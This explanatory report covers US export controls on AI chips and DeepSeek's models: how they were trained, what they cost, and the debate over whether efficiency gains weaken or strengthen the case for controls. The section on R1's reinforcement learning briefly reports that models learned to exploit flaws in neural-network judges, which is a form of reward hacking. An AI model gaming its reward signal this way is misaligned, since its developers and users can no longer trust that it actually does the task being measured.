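# US chip export controls and the assumption that AI progress depends on compute

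## What the chip controls restrict and what they assume

US export controls on AI chips require American companies, and many foreign ones, to get a US government license before selling the most powerful AI processors to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department introduced the controls in October 2022 and has revised them many times since. They cover the chips, the computers that contain them, the memory used alongside them, and the machines used to make them. The controls rest on the premise that AI progress depends on compute, the computing work available to train or run AI systems, so a country with fewer chips will have weaker AI. This premise was publicly disputed in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released what AFP described as a low-cost, high-quality chatbot. Some observers concluded that good engineering had made the controls pointless, while others concluded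 that it had made chips more valuable.

### Compute, training and inference

Developers make a modern AI system out of data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats these as the three technical inputs and adds the people who combine them. (Several of its authors, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI, which competes with Chinese developers.) The resulting model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. For a language model, the first and longest stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question. One training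 run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular services answer questions for millions of people, and Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute already went to inference by early 2024.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. In October 2023 the Biden administration required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government, a level that no publicly known model had reached when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of that period, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, and a well-run training job might get 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly 8,000 years on a single H100 and a little over three months on 30,000 of them.

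Getting the chips in a training run to work together is difficult because they are all adjusting the same model and have to exchange results constantly. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data, so its contribution depends on how fast it calculates, how fast its memory supplies it with numbers, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The need for fast exchange is also why large runs take place in specialized data centers, which are expensive, use a lot of power and are hard to hide.

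The reason to build at this scale is an empirical regularity known as a scaling law: as training compute rises, a model's error falls along a predictable curve. Researchers often write it as

error = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that they fit to experiments. The exponent α is small. If it were 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the error by only about 11 percent. Steady improvement therefore takes repeated multiplication of compute, and developers have supplied it: Sastry and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models had been doubling about every six months since the early 2010s.

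A chip shortage that leaves a developer with half its rival's compute puts it one doubling behind, or about six months at the pace just given. A shortage that leaves it with a tenth puts it a little over three doublings behind, or about 20 months. These delays are in compute alone, and they would translate into delays in capability only if both sides used equally good methods.

### The supply chain and its chokepoints

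Making an AI chip involves several companies. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuit. A fabrication company, most often TSMC in Taiwan, prints it onto silicon with lithography scanners. The most advanced scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, come from one Dutch firm, ASML. A few companies, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data to the processor fast enough for AI work. Packaging plants then mount the processor and memory side by side on a common base.

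Several of these stages are chokepoints, where a government that can influence a handful of companies can cut a buyer off from the whole product. Sastry and colleagues name design, EUV lithography and fabrication as stages that a small number of firms dominate, and they contrast chips with the other inputs to AI. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold, whereas anyone who has an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. On this account, governments restrict chips partly because chips matter and partly because they are the input governments can control.

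Many of the companies at the chokepoints are not American, and the United States reaches them through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the United States claims authority over any product made with American design software or American-designed production equipment, even if the product contains no American parts and never enters American territory. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses at least one of these, so the claim covers most of the world's advanced chips.

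### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rule, which took effect on October 7, 2022, required a license to export chips above a set performance level, and computers containing them, to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it would deny most applications by default. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, items for Chinese supercomputers, and help from American citizens and companies with advanced chip production in China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls it the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China.

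In October 2023 the bureau tightened the performance limits, because Nvidia and others had designed chips that fell just below the old limits. It also extended the license requirement to more countries, including several in the Middle East, and to the foreign operations of companies headquartered in China. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) records.

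The most ambitious rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule exempted 18 allies and partners, set individual caps for many other countries, and presumed that licenses for the most sensitive countries would be denied. In May 2025, shortly before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

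Policy toward sales in China itself changed direction twice within the year. In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia that it needed a license to ship the H20, a weaker chip that the company had developed for the Chinese market. In July Nvidia said that the government would grant the license, though AFP notes that Beijing then reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, to "approved customers in China", and in January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote the change into its licensing policy. Reuters reports that, according to data the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026, sales of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies were approved between December 2025 and May 2026. Not all of those chips were necessarily delivered, but approvals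 on that scale are far from a presumption of denial.

The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, added license requirements for countries through which smugglers were thought to route chips, and for the first time restricted the supply of chips to data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. By the end of 2026, American policy was looser than in 2022 about which chips China could buy, but stricter about where else Chinese companies could use them.

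### The official rationale

The reasons stated in the rules are mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cites a human rights concern, the use of AI to monitor and track citizens.

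These reasons concern particular uses, yet the controls apply to the whole country. The bureau attributes this to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. Under that policy, an American seller often cannot tell whether a product will end up in a weapons program, so the older rules, which applied only when a seller knew of a forbidden use, are much less effective. The officials therefore restricted the product for every buyer in China, with a few exceptions. That choice follows from their premise, but it means a rule with a narrow military purpose also holds back commercial AI developers who may have nothing to do with weapons.

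A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explicitly linked the controls to AI models. It argues that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips for the "development and deployment" of such models to surpass American military capabilities. The department gave another reason with its December 2024 rule. The accompanying press release, quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, refers to limiting China's ability to "indigenize" the production of advanced technologies, meaning to make the chips itself.

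Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. He rejected that standard for advanced logic and memory chips, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also pointed to the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken it on the battlefield.

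Sullivan spoke of a lead in chips and took for granted that it would produce a lead in AI and, through AI, in military power. In later statements, officials came closer to naming AI leadership itself as the goal. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said around the turn of 2025 that the United States led the world in AI and that it was "critical that we keep it that way", AFP reported. These statements by the government about its own policy are good evidence of what officials wanted, but they don't show that the controls achieve it.

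### Three aims that are easily confused

The official statements contain at least three aims, and much of the argument about whether the controls "work" comes from people having different aims in mind.

One aim is a lead at the frontier, meaning that the best American models should be better than the best Chinese ones. A natural measure is the capability gap, the number of months by which Chinese models trail the best US models in reaching the same measured performance. Because the standard is relative, the aim can be met even if Chinese AI improves quickly, as long as American AI stays ahead.

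Another aim is to deny China particular military or dangerous uses. The standard here is absolute, because a model strong enough to help design a weapon or break into a power grid would be dangerous in China's hands even if the United States had a better one. Compute controls work better against some of these uses than others. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialized military AI may need little compute, so controls on large quantities of chips would miss it. Simulating nuclear explosions, by contrast, requires a supercomputer rather than a language model, so more efficient chatbot training would not reduce the computing power it needs.

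The remaining aim is to limit how widely China can deploy AI. A country may have an excellent model and still lack the chips to run it for hundreds of millions of users, its factories or its armed forces. Success depends much more on the total stock of chips China can use for inference than on the quality of its best cluster. This aim gets less attention in the official texts, though the word "deployment" in the 2023 rule covers it. The new limits on rented computing power also apply to Chinese companies' use of it for either training or inference.

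One event can therefore look like both a success and a failure of the controls. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model equal to the best American model of nine months earlier. The United States has kept its lead, but if the older American model was already good enough for a dangerous use, the controls have failed to deny China that capability. The release also provides almost no evidence of how many copies of the model China can run.

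### The four claims behind the controls

Refusing an export license weakens Chinese AI only if four assumptions hold: more compute makes AI more capable, other inputs cannot replace compute, the rules cover the chips that matter, and China cannot get enough compute in some other way. Any one of these can be false while the others are true, and each can be true only in part or only for a few years.

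The claim that compute yields capability rests mainly on scaling laws, which support it strongly for the kind of AI that researchers have studied most. Sastry and colleagues concede that their focus on deep learning, the approach behind today's large models, biases their analysis toward finding compute important. They also call training compute only a rough proxy for what a model can do. The claim would fail if returns to compute flattened or if progress came to depend on something else. It could survive in a different form if compute remained decisive but developers used it at a different stage of a model's life.

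DeepSeek's results seemed to bear most directly on whether other inputs can replace compute. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations. The standard example is the Transformer, the model design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use. Sastry and colleagues observe that its inventors used amounts of data and compute similar to those already available, and that the design then greatly increased the gains from both. Better data, more skilled staff and the outputs of a stronger model might also substitute for compute, and export controls on chips do not directly restrict any of these. Still, a method that lets a developer do more with each chip helps developers with many chips as well as those with few, so a saving in compute does not by itself show that an advantage in chips has disappeared.

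To cover a chip, a rule has to describe it by measurable properties, such as arithmetic speed. A company can then design a chip that stays under the limit on those properties but performs well on others, as happened after October 2022. The rules also leave out most consumer hardware, and Sastry and colleagues note that gaming chips are becoming powerful enough for some of the uses the controls were meant to prevent. More fundamentally, the properties that matter depend on how developers build and use AI, so a rule that fits one generation of methods may fit the next badly.

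Finally, China can get compute without openly buying restricted chips. It can make its own chips, pool larger numbers of weaker ones, draw on stockpiles, smuggle, or rent. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls assume it is possible to check who uses a chip after its sale, to detect diversion through third countries, and to stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or assembling it from lesser chips. He argues that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers containing Nvidia chips, according to Reuters. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally use restricted chips remotely in data centers outside China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final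 Rule* (2026).

How much compute a country needs depends on its aim. One developer with a very large cluster may be able to train a model near the frontier even if the rest of the country is short of chips. Running such models across an economy and an army takes far more chips, so a leak in the controls that is large enough for training may make little difference to deployment on that scale.

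## What DeepSeek built, and what it cost

DeepSeek released two models that much of the later debate conflated. V3, released in December 2024, is a general language model that the company pretrained from scratch. R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The well-known cost of about $5.6 million is for V3 alone. Both models are open-weight, meaning DeepSeek published their parameters, so anyone can measure their size and test their performance. Outsiders mostly have to rely on DeepSeek's own papers for how it trained the models and how much it spent.

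### How V3 saved compute

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, because Nvidia designed it to comply with the 2022 export limits.

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters, so a model twice as large needs about twice as many operations per token. In V3, most layers replace the single large network with many small ones, called experts. A router scores each token against every expert and sends it to the eight highest-scoring ones, while a shared part of the layer processes all tokens. As a result, only 37 billion parameters, about 5.5 percent of the total,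 are active for any one token.

Routing works badly if a few experts attract most of the tokens, because the chips that hold those experts fall behind while the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustable bias to each expert's routing score. After every training step, it lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. The mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, since all 671 billion parameters still have to be stored.

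V3 also uses less memory for attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. A standard model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and with long texts these can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 stores one compressed list per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. This helps mostly at inference, so it explains little of the low training cost.

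The third technique was to do most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones. This doubles a chip's theoretical speed and reduces memory use, but 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, and one unusually large value can reduce the precision of all the values scaled with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 values at a time. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which produced errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. To correct this, it moved the partial sums to more precise circuits at short intervals. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the error of the 8-bit version stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's.

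Finally, DeepSeek had to work around the H800's slow links. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens travel between chips in every layer, and without a fix the run would have spent about as much time on communication as on calculation. Data moves at 160 gigabytes per second within a server of eight chips, but at only 50 between servers. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers, sent it across the slow links once per server, and passed it on to the right chips over the fast links inside. It also scheduled the work so that the chips exchanged data for one batch of text while calculating on another. To do this, it wrote its own low-level communication code and reserved part of every chip to run it. The company reports that nearly all of the communication then overlapped with calculation.

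Six operations per active parameter per token is the usual estimate for pretraining, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That total is about a thirtieth of the American reporting threshold of 2023. Dividing the total by the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for pretraining gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each H800, or a third of the chip's 16-bit peak. The true speed was somewhat higher, since the estimate leaves out part of the computation for attention, but it was still ordinary for a large run. The reported hours are therefore plausible for a model of this size and this much text. The calculation also suggests that V3 was cheap mainly because it needed few operations. The 8-bit arithmetic and the communication code let DeepSeek train a model whose experts were spread across slowly connected chips at a normal speed.

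In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though scores on individual tests varied widely. V3 solved 39.2 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, while Sonnet solved 16.0 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, V3 solved 42.0 percent and Sonnet solved 50.8 percent.

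### R1 and automatically checked answers

To make R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. The company first applied RL directly to the pretrained V3 and called the result R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. For each question, the model writes 16 attempts, which a program checks by fixed rules. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against test cases. The model also gets a small reward for putting its reasoning in the required format.

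The training signal for each attempt is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the reward for the attempt. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right attempt then gets a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far the model may move at once. Nobody grades the individual steps of reasoning. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network as the judge for these questions, because models learn to exploit a judge's flaws and because retraining the judge takes more compute.

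Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to go back over its own work. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added further stages for R1. It trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, rewarded it for staying in one language, trained it on selected answers and ordinary writing tasks, and finished with a round of RL that also covered helpfulness and safety. A program can't check those two qualities against a correct answer, so DeepSeek used neural networks to judge them. It used these networks only in the final 400 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when they were used for longer.

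R1 roughly matched o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME 2024 math exam, compared with 79.2 percent for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent. DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports.

### The 5.6 million dollars

The V3 report gives the chip-hours for each stage and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek did the same for R1 in a supplement to the revised R1 paper, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

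| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: preparing example data | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
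| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

The $294,000 figure for R1 covers only what DeepSeek did after it had V3, so the two models together cost about $5.87 million. R1 took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as V3. At this scale, reinforcement learning added little to the cost for a developer that already had a strong pretrained model.

Renting the chips for the successful run would have cost the reported $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, any failed runs and the purchase of the chips. Some of V3's post-training data came from an R1-series model, whose cost is not included either. The R1 figure omits the trial experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

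Buying the chips would have cost far more than renting them for two months. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei values 50,000 chips of the H100's generation at around $1 billion, or about $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster come to about $41 million, more than seven times the headline figure of $5.6 million. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls. He accepts the $5.6 million as the cost of one training run, but notes that outsiders can verify only the model's size, not the number of tokens it was trained on.

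### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek's papers list the chips used for particular runs: 2,048 H800s for V3, 512 for R1, and some A100s for experiments. The most widely quoted estimate of its total number of chips comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Amodei cites it as 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips but says nobody can be certain it is true. If it is, he guesses that DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as the major American developers.

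The types of chips DeepSeek had are also in dispute. Amodei at first spoke of 50,000 H100s in interviews, then corrected this to a reported mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Export controls had covered the H100 since its release, so he concludes that any H100s must have been smuggled. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and the H20 was still legal when he wrote. Nvidia, which made the chips, said DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". Neither Amodei nor Nvidia is a neutral source, and an estimate of the total doesn't show how many chips of each type DeepSeek had.

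V3's official training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which is equivalent to running 50,000 chips for 56 hours or 12,500 chips for a little over nine days. If DeepSeek had close to either number of chips, that training run was a small part of the computing they did in a year, and plenty of time was left for research.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei argues that V3's low cost was roughly what anyone following the field should have expected. Developers regularly find ways to reach the same performance with less compute, and he guesses that together these cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by then. He also judges V3 to be weaker than Sonnet by an amount that corresponds to a factor of two in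 compute, so a model like V3 should have cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

He says that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train but declines to give an exact figure. V3 was about five times cheaper if Sonnet cost $30 million, and about nine times cheaper if it cost $50 million. On either figure, V3 was close to the trend and possibly short of it.

But the conclusion depends heavily on his inputs, and the annual factor of four is a guess. In 2020 his own team measured a factor of 1.68 a year from better algorithms alone, though he thinks progress has sped up since. At the older rate, a model twice as weak as Sonnet should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper after a year, and V3 would be clearly ahead of the trend. He also points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost users about ten times less than the original GPT-4, released 15 months earlier, and outscored it on almost every test. But user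 prices also reflect profit margins and inference costs, so they are a loose guide to training costs.

The factor of two is also a judgment. Amodei calls it generous to DeepSeek, and he emphasizes real-world coding, where Sonnet was better. Someone who cared more about competition mathematics could rate the models equal or V3 higher. If the models are equal, the expected saving falls to a factor of three or four, and V3 is somewhat ahead of the trend.

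Outsiders cannot check the remaining input, Sonnet's cost, and OpenAI has not published the cost of GPT-4o. Meta published the chip-hours for its largest open-weight model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares that model with V3. Meta used 30.84 million hours on H100s, a better chip than the H800, for a model whose performance was similar to V3's or worse. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took, and would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. Meta released Llama 3.1 about five months before V3 came out. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by less than half in five months, so compared with Llama 3.1, V3 was far ahead of the trend.

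Part of the explanation is that Llama 3.1 was expensive for its quality. It is not a mixture of experts, so all 405 billion of its parameters are active for every token, about 11 times V3's 37 billion. If the two developers trained on similar amounts of text, that difference would account for the whole gap in chip-hours. V3 was much cheaper than the American run whose cost is public. Only Anthropic and OpenAI know whether it was also cheaper than what they could already do, and the evidence that it wasn't comes from a competitor.

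### The market reaction

Investors took little notice of V3 when its report and the cost figure came out in December, and reacted only after R1. By January 24, 2025, R1 was tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Within days Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent, a drop Amodei called "baffling". He considered V3 the real innovation and suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because users could see its reasoning, which was hidden in o1.

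The $5.6 million was the rent for a single training run, while the billions American companies were spending also paid for research, staff, data centers and inference. If the fleet estimate is right, DeepSeek itself had about $1 billion worth of chips. Investors may have taken $5.6 million to be the full cost of competing with the best American developers. That would help explain the fall, since it would have meant those developers were buying far more chips than they needed.

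### What V3.2 and V4 added

In its later papers, DeepSeek continues the same line of engineering and is frank about its limits. V3.2, from December 2025, reduces the computation that attention needs on long texts. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the new model first scores the earlier tokens with a small component that needs little computation, then applies full attention only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one in 64. DeepSeek added this method to an existing model by training it on another 946 billion tokens, about 6 percent of the amount it had used for V3.

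Meanwhile, DeepSeek was spending more on RL. V3.2's post-training cost more than 10 percent as much as its pretraining, about double the share for R1, and DeepSeek attributes much of the model's improvement to this increase. It reports reasoning scores close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5, but acknowledges that V3.2 knows less about the world than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs". It plans to correct this with more pretraining compute.

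V3.2 also often needs longer answers. In programming contests, a variant that DeepSeek trained to reason at greater length was rated 2701, almost the same as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro at 2708, but it used an average of 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. Using more tokens can make a model expensive per solved problem even if each token is cheap.

V4 followed in 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb as before gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, three times V3's total. At V3's speed per chip, that would take nearly 8 million H800 hours and cost about $16 million in rent, though the real cost depends on hardware and methods that differ from V3's. At the historical pace for notable models, one doubling every six months, DeepSeek's training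 compute would have grown about eightfold in the year and a half between the two reports.

The smaller version is better evidence of efficiency. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or three quarters of what V3 took. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in the company's internal tests. DeepSeek had therefore trained a better base model with less compute than it needed in 2024, though the comparison does not show how many times more efficient its training had become. On reasoning, the company placed V4-Pro three to six months behind the best models of the time.

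V4's main saving is again on long texts. It merges the stored keys and values of neighboring tokens into single entries, and some layers merge many more tokens into each entry than others do. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per new token that V3.2 would need, and a tenth of the attention memory. These savings apply to running the model and are much smaller on short texts.

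The inference costs in the V3.2 paper come from DeepSeek's live service, which ran on H800s, so in late 2025 the company was still serving users with a chip that Nvidia had been unable to sell to China since October 2023. For V4, DeepSeek refined its method of transferring data between chips while they calculate, and concluded that the model could run at full speed on slower links than before. It estimated that each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that more speed than this brings little benefit.

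DeepSeek tested this method on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend, the main Chinese alternative, and measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times on general inference. This result shows that an important component of V4 works on Chinese hardware, but not that DeepSeek pretrained the model on it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) goes further, covering the post-training of V4 models on a large Ascend system, with all parameters adjustable. But post-training starts from a finished pretrained model, and in DeepSeek's published accounts it has taken far less compute than pretraining.

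## The case that efficiency makes chips matter more

The fall in Nvidia's share price in January 2025 made sense if cheaper training meant that developers would buy fewer chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further, suggesting that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers toward more efficient methods. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion and wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier. Within about a week, researchers at two think tanks, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation, had published similar arguments. Anthropic extended the case in a policy paper in May 2026.

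### From a better method to a bigger model

Amodei starts from the scaling law, which he illustrates with made-up figures. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. A better method has a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. With a multiplier of 2, the 40 percent model costs $5 million and the 60 percent model $50 million. Amodei says every leading developer regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10.

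The saving applies along the whole curve, including the part nobody has reached yet. A developer with a budget of $100 million can therefore either save half of it or train a model that would previously have cost $200 million. Amodei claims that developers choose the better model because greater capability is so valuable that only their finances limit what they spend. In his view, people who expected DeepSeek's methods to reduce demand for chips were treating AI as a product of fixed quality.

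Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim point out in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that a developer can use an efficiency gain either to re-create an existing capability with less compute or to reach a more advanced one with the same compute. DeepSeek did the former. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, could use DeepSeek's techniques to train stronger models, unless they had already made similar discoveries and kept them private.

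Amodei's figures also show a limit of this step, which is that a shared discovery preserves the leader's advantage without enlarging it. Suppose one developer can spend $100 million and its rival $10 million, so their models solve 60 and 40 percent of the tasks. If both adopt a method with a multiplier of two, each score rises by about 6 points and the leader is still 20 points ahead.

Efficiency gains could make a chip advantage more valuable through deployment or research. If every chip does twice as much work, a country with ten times as many chips gets ten times as much extra output. More chips also allow more research experiments, which lead to further efficiency gains. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", and expects this feedback loop to tighten as AI models do more of the research.

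### When a saving raises total demand

The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argues by analogy that if Henry Ford had found a way to make his cars go ten times as far on the same gas, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. Economists call the extra use of a resource that follows an efficiency gain a rebound effect. When total use rises, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

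The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds:

compute demanded = AI work done × compute per unit of work.

If a new method cuts the compute needed per unit of work to a quarter, total demand for compute rises only if people want more than four times as much work. Economists call this response the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, cutting the price to a quarter raises use eightfold, so demand for compute doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, use only doubles, so demand for compute falls by half.

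*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) documents a roughly 600-fold decline in the price per token between 2020 and 2026, but it attributes the faster decline after May 2024 to competition, so compute per token probably fell by less. *State of AI* (2026) gives mixed evidence on how users respond to lower prices. It covers 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It finds that demand is inelastic overall, which taken alone would mean that cheaper AI reduces the need for chips. It also finds some evidence of the Jevons paradox for very cheap, fast models, which people used for far more tasks. But differences in use between cheap and expensive models mostly reflect how customers choose among them, so they are weak evidence of how total use grows when all prices fall for years.

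Developers' spending fits Amodei's prediction better. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest 77 percent more that year than the $410 billion they invested in 2025. Alvin Graylin, a critic of the controls, puts AI investment by US tech firms even higher in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, at over $800 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. On a smaller scale, DeepSeek also used more compute as its methods improved, pretraining V4-Pro with about three times V3's compute.

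Unit costs fell and total spending rose, which is consistent with the rebound argument but doesn't prove that the savings caused the spending. Companies might have invested as much without the savings, because money was easy to raise, because they feared falling behind, or because reasoning models use more compute per answer. Much of the investment also reflects companies' expectations of future demand, which could be wrong.

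### Total compute and single models

If the value of chips lies partly in deployment, one impressive Chinese model is weak evidence of whether the controls work. Heim makes this argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), where he also predicted that China would probably match American models that year. He compares chips to production lines. A factory with only a few can still build one flagship product, but it can't produce it in volume or develop many others. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train leading models, so a country with much less compute can set aside enough for one project, though this leaves less for experiments, other developers and users.

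Heim compares AI systems to virtual employees and says that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, could field proportionally more of them. The chart published with his article shows the United States with 77 percent of compute and China with 12 percent, which is closer to six times. Either ratio would be a large advantage if companies and government agencies can find useful work for so many AI systems.

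The Foundation for American Innovation agrees that the controls are mainly about China's total resources and accepts that the capabilities of 2024 will spread whatever governments do. But it argued in January 2025 that the controls had barely begun to constrain Chinese developers. The controls had taken full effect only in October 2023, and a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and ship, so these developers were still using hardware bought under looser rules. The Foundation expected the American lead in hardware to grow as Chinese stockpiles aged. Both organizations wanted tighter rules, starting with a ban on sales of the H20 to China.

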